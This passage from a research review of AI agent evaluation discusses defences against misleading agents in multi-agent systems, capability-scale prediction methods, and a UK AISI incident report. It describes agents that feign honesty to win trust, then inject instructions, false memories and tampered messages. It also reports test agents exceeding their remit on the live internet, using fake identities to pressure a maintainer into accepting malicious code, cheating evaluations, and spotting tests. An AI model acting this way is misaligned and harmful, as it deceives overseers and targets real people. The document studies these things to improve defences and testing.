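The main protective measure that Abedini and colleagues tested was a trust score attached to every message. The owner of the system sets questions with known answers, checks what each agent answers before any discussion, and tells the others to give more weight to agents with better records. In the warm-up version, the owner sets the scores using ten questions and doesn't change them afterwards. In the sparse version, all agents start with equal scores, and the owner updates them on a random 20% of the later questions. The combined version does both.

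The researchers also tried a misleading agent that answers honestly during the warm-up. The table shows attack success averaged over the layouts.

| Model | No scores | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, honest at first | Combined, honest at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
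| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up scores worked very well against an agent that was always misleading, but they were far worse than no scores against one that behaved well at first, because the prompt told everyone to follow the most trusted member. Updating the scores later repaired much of the damage, but the combined version still averaged 22%, the same as with no scores. The adaptive agent in this test knew when the warm-up took place, which Abedini and colleagues call the worst case. A system owner who cannot rule that out would do better to keep updating the scores at random times than to fix them permanently.

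### Screening messages before they arrive

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before its recipient acts on it, whereas trust scores rate the sender. The system represents every agent's role, memory and history as numbers and adds the incoming message. A small neural network then passes the result along the communication links to estimate how the message would spread. A second part, trained only on records of normal operation, tries to reconstruct the estimated outcome, and a large error means that the outcome looks unusual.

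The alarm threshold for a set of normal errors $S$ is

$$\tau = \text{median}(S) + k \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(S),$$

where MAD is the median distance from the median and $k$ is normally 3. If a message from outside exceeds the threshold, SAIGuard blocks it. If someone has tampered with a message between two honest agents, it discards the message and has the sender write a new one.

Most of the tests used eight agents based on GPT-4o-mini, three attack instances and four kinds of attack: planted instructions, misuse of tools, false memories and altered messages. The table shows average attack success.

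| Layout | No defence | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 35.6% | 5.1% |
| Tree | 33.4% | 5.2% |
| Star | 36.2% | 4.6% |
| Random links | 33.3% | 6.6% |

SAIGuard raised average task accuracy under attack from 64% to 90%. The best of the six other defences reduced attack success to 16.5% and reached 80% accuracy. In further tests with 20, 50 and 80 agents, attacks succeeded less often with SAIGuard than with that defence or no defence in every layout.

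Without a defence, layout seems to make almost no difference in Shi and colleagues' results, whereas Abedini and colleagues found a large one. Some opposite effects cancel out in Shi and colleagues' averages. Going from a chain to a star raised the success rate of false memories from 40% to 61% but lowered that of altered messages from 21% to 7%. Abedini and colleagues also found their largest effect by comparing different positions for a single attacker, which Shi and colleagues did not do. The safety of a layout therefore depends on the kind of attack and where it enters.

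Simulating how messages spread seems to add little to SAIGuard's ability to detect attacks. On the false-memory attacks, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 98.7% with the simulation and 96.0% without it. The attacks also came from existing collections and did not adapt to the detector. An attacker that adapts can change the result a lot, as the failure of the warm-up trust scores shows.

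### Changing incentives or changing structure

Contracts and layouts solve different problems. Every agent can be honest and understand the game, yet still free-ride by keeping its tokens. A contract removes the reason to do so, but only for agents that respond to payoffs. The misleading agent in the layout experiments was instructed to defend a wrong answer and had no points to lose, so a fine would give it no reason to stop. Moving a free rider to the edge of a network limits which agents it can persuade but leaves free-riding just as profitable.

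A contract requires someone who can observe each agent's actions and enforce the payments. A designer can usually change the communication layout without the agents' consent, but this increases the number of messages. Thirty agents need 29 links in a star and 435 in a complete network. Centralisation is often convenient for other reasons, as with the single defender that had access to every host in the cyber ranges, so designers may prefer to protect the hub rather than remove it.

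Theory is more useful for predicting the effect of an agent's position than for choosing rules. A designer who knows where a misleading agent could enter can expect its effect to follow the order hub, complete network, leaf. That order follows from the equations and held on average across six models. For contracts, mediators and reputation, theory shows only that cooperation is possible, so the designer has to test which rule works with the models in use. Testing is especially important for reputation, where the models' behaviour contradicted the theory in two ways.

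Neither line of research shows how incentives and layout interact. A tester could run a public goods game in a star network and in a complete network, with and without contracts in each, and let the agents discuss each contract before they vote. If a self-interested hub could persuade the leaves to accept a contract that favoured the hub, how well the rule that worked best in CoopEval performs would depend on the layout.

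## Whether test results predict behaviour elsewhere

People usually test an agent to learn how it will behave outside the test. They may want to predict its success on new tasks of the same kind, on harder tasks, or in real use. Each prediction needs stronger assumptions than the one before.

### New tasks, harder tasks and real use

If an agent passes 120 of 200 tasks picked at random from a large collection, its success rate on the whole collection is probably between 53% and 67%. This assumes only that the choice was random and that the agent had not seen the tasks in training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts such statistical predictions but cautions that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. GENSTRAT's accurate forecast for ten new card games was also a prediction of this kind, since the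 new games came from the same generator as the earlier ones.

A forecast for harder tasks also assumes that success keeps falling along the same curve. In a hypothetical example, an agent passes 95% of tasks at level 1, 88% at level 2 and 73% at level 3. A logistic curve through these points gives 27% at level 5. But if tasks above level 3 require something new, such as keeping track of a plan for several hours, the true rate could be close to zero, and no amount of testing at the first three levels would reveal this. Extrapolation can also underestimate performance, as when two models far exceeded UK AISI's time-horizon trend.

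In real use, the setting changes as well as the tasks. Users phrase requests in their own way, the scaffold may offer different tools, safeguards are on, and defenders may respond. To forecast real use from test results, a tester has to assume that these differences don't matter or know how much each one does. Real tasks may well be easier than the test, so the forecast isn't necessarily too optimistic, but the test alone can't show whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

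### Rating tasks by what they demand

The main attempt at a general method replaces a single level of difficulty with a list of the abilities that a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

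The two remaining scales are atypicality, which rates how unlikely a model is to have seen the question before, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer it. Time horizons also rely on how long tasks take people, but here time is the basis of only one of 18 scales. Ten easy sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, have more volume than a single sum but require no more mathematical ability. A time horizon can't distinguish a long series of easy steps from one hard problem that takes equally long.

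GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written description and three examples for each level. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on joint ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on a scale using only the questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level and define its ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge.

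This figure depends much less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Llama correctly answered 62% of the questions used for its curve. Repeating the hardest ones many times would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

Ability estimates above 5 are less reliable. The collection has few questions at level 5, and the best models still succeed on many of them, so their success curves fall to 50% only beyond the levels tested. To control the upper end of each curve, the researchers add an artificial data point of zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 therefore partly reflects this choice and is a poor guide to tasks harder than those in the collection.

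The levels were also spaced by a rule of thumb at first, with each step up supposed to divide the share of people who could succeed by roughly the same factor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces this rule with estimates based on people's actual success rates.

### How well demand ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Each predictor used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers compared this approach with a predictor based on word embeddings, which represent the text of a question as numbers, and with a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the text.

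Each cell in the table gives two measures. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A predictor that gave every question the model's average score would get 0.5. The second is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, so lower is better. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

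| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

The demand ratings were no better than fine-tuning at separating successes from failures on random questions. Their advantage appeared on new benchmarks, where they still ranked a success above a failure three times in four, while the embeddings did slightly worse than chance. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026), which uses a different statistical model, also treats prediction across scenarios as the harder problem.

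The predictions held up least well for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on random questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers think the AUROC falls on new benchmarks mainly because the collection covers too few combinations of demands. They also point to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail, so the method may need harder questions each time models improve.

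Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the version of this work published in *Nature*, reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were about 88% accurate on new tasks. In the 2025 preprint, the forecasts for these two models had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on random questions, but 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

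These experiments held out whole tasks and benchmarks but not whole levels of difficulty, so they don't directly test how well the predictor works on tasks harder than those it was trained on. A researcher could test this by training the predictor on questions rated 3 or lower and checking how well it forecasts results at levels 4 and 5.

### From questions to agents

The collection contains only text questions. Few of them involve acting over several steps, and only around 300 counted towards the scale for modelling other minds. The collection therefore provides little evidence about agents or about games in which the best move depends on an opponent.

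*Scales++* (2025) extends the approach by using the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, apply a similar method to jobs. They wrote 18 scales of their own and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 questions. They dropped two scales, one for attention and resisting impulses and one for remembering to do something later, because the two models' ratings barely matched. Both abilities are probably important in long agent runs, so a profile without them may miss a common reason for failure.

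Any such method also has to decide how abilities combine. Let $m_k$ be a system's ability minus the task's demand on scale $k$, for the $K$ scales that the task uses. Prunty and colleagues set the chance of success to

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-\tau m_k}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. When $\tau$ is close to 0, the formula averages the gaps, so a strength can make up for a weakness. When $\tau$ is large, only the weakest ability counts.

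Suppose a task has two demands, the system exceeds one by 3 and falls short of the other by 1, and $\alpha = 0$. Averaging the two differences gives a 73% chance of success, and counting only the shortfall gives 27%. The researchers chose $\tau = 1$, which gives 42%, because it worked best overall for recovering the known abilities of 20 simulated agents. But the simulation used the same formula, so it can't show which value fits real tasks. In a long intrusion, one missing skill may stop the whole attempt, which would be consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores on single cyber tasks and its complete failure on Zero Energy.

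To apply the profiles to work, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to rate which abilities matter most for their activities. The resulting scores compare how well systems suit an activity but do not estimate how often they will succeed at it. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do study agents, on four collections of coding tasks. Their formula for the chance that model $m$ with scaffold $s$ completes task $j$ is

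$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$ are the abilities of the model and the scaffold and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the task. They estimate $\beta_j$ for new tasks from the task's description, code, tests and correct solution. The predictions were significantly better than ones based on average success rates, including for new pairings of a model and a scaffold and for whole new benchmarks.

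The formula assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which may not hold when developers train a model to use one particular scaffold. The method also can't make predictions for a model or scaffold missing from the data, such as a newly released model. None of the coding tasks has an opponent. Because the difficulty estimates draw partly on the correct solution, they are more useful to test designers than to people with a real, unsolved problem.

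All these methods treat more ability as better, which doesn't work for tendencies such as risk-taking, because an agent can take too many risks or too few. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) therefore gives each task a range of suitable tendencies, and an agent is less likely to succeed if it falls on either side of that range. For example, an agent that slightly prefers red may wrongly choose a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but it would need a much stronger preference to choose red if the blue pot held $200.

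The researchers gave 12 models prompts at seven strengths, for example from strongly risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse, and measured the resulting tendency. For most models and tendencies, the correlation between prompt and measurement was at least 0.9, so the measure responds to deliberate changes. Some models followed the prompts less closely, and one small Qwen 3 model had a correlation of only 0.41 for risk.

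Adding tendencies to the capability ratings raised the AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen, and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 on ones it had. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more for agents, long tasks and social settings, but leave those cases to future work.

### Unsanctioned actions in a UK AISI test

A cyber test in July 2026 showed how hard such tendencies are to forecast. UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents in ten of these runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

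| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

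The behaviour occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). The 95% confidence interval would be 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a single decision may have affected several runs. The difference between the models is also less certain than the table suggests. AISI's public account does not divide the counts between the two ranges, so readers can't tell from it whether the new range made the behaviour more likely.

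Several features of the set-up contributed:

- The agents had access to the open internet, which the institute had allowed so that they could download tools.
- The developers' cyber safeguards were off.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outside people and systems alone.
- In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.
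- The monitoring was not designed to follow the test as it ran.

The prompt mistake can't be the full explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. Their internet access was deliberate, so they did not break out of the test environment. In four other incidents described by Anthropic, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Those incidents are weaker evidence of a willingness to harm real people, because Claude had reason to think that none were involved.

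A week before the incident, UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so it could have expected agents to look for shortcuts. But it did not foresee how far they would go with an open internet connection. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes testing whether models will misbehave as a much harder scientific problem than testing what they can do.

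AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It has since begun adding detailed network controls to its ranges, and staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, as well as checks to confirm that every task can be solved within its rules. Test designers are to assume from the start that a capable agent may try to exceed its remit. These changes should make tests safer, but they make them less like an attack by someone with unrestricted internet access. A tester may therefore need to simulate the missing outside services.

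UK AISI can't be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. Agents sometimes find clues that they are in a test. In April 2026, the institute reported that an agent confined to a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures. A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use, which makes test results weaker evidence of how it would behave there.

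### What an intervention needs

A forecast can be accurate without showing how to change the outcome. Tasks that demand a lot of one ability usually demand a lot of others too, which is why Prunty and colleagues had to merge 16 scales into eight. A predictor could forecast failure from any of these demands without identifying which one caused it. To find the cause, a tester has to change one demand while holding the others fixed.

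The July incident has the same problem, since most of the contributing features were present together. A safer follow-up would use a closed copy of the range, with simulated outside people and services. The tester could give a randomly chosen half of the runs an explicit rule against acting outside the range and keep everything else the same. Restoring the whole environment before each run would prevent one agent from influencing the next.

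Such an experiment may need more runs than the original test. If 21% of runs without the rule contained an unsanctioned action, the tester would need about 43 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 2%. For the same chance of detecting a drop to half the original rate, the tester would need about 190 in each group.

UK AISI has already used simulations for this kind of testing. It reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Because the result compares models, it does not by itself show which change to the set-up would reduce the behaviour.

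A controlled experiment shows what a change does only in the setting tested, so the tester has to repeat it in the setting of interest. Knowing the mechanism can help the tester choose what to try, as when equations predicted an agent's influence from its position in a network. But effects can reverse when conditions change. Fixed trust scores, for example, had the opposite effect when a misleading agent behaved well at first.

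To repeat the test of the rule against outside actions, the company would use its own scaffold, safeguards and everyday tasks. It could add the rule to a random half of its agents' jobs, block any action outside the agents' permissions in every job, and compare how often agents attempt such actions with and without the rule. The agents would also have less reason to suspect a test, because they would be doing ordinary work.
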